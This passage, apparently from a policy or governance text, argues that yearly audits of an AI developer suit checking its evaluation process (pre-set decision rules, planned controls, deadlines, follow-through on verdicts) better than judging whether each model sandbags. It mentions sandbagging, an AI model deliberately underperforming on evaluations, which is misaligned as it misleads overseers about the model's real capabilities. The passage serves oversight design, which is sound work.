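A yearly audit of a developer can't replace an audit of each model, because the developer may release and retire several models between audits. It is better suited to checking the developer's process, such as whether it wrote its decision rule before testing, ran the controls it had planned, met its deadlines and took the action attached to each verdict. An auditor can check these things without settling whether a particular model sandbags, but the rule must be specific enough for the auditor to tell whether the developer followed it.
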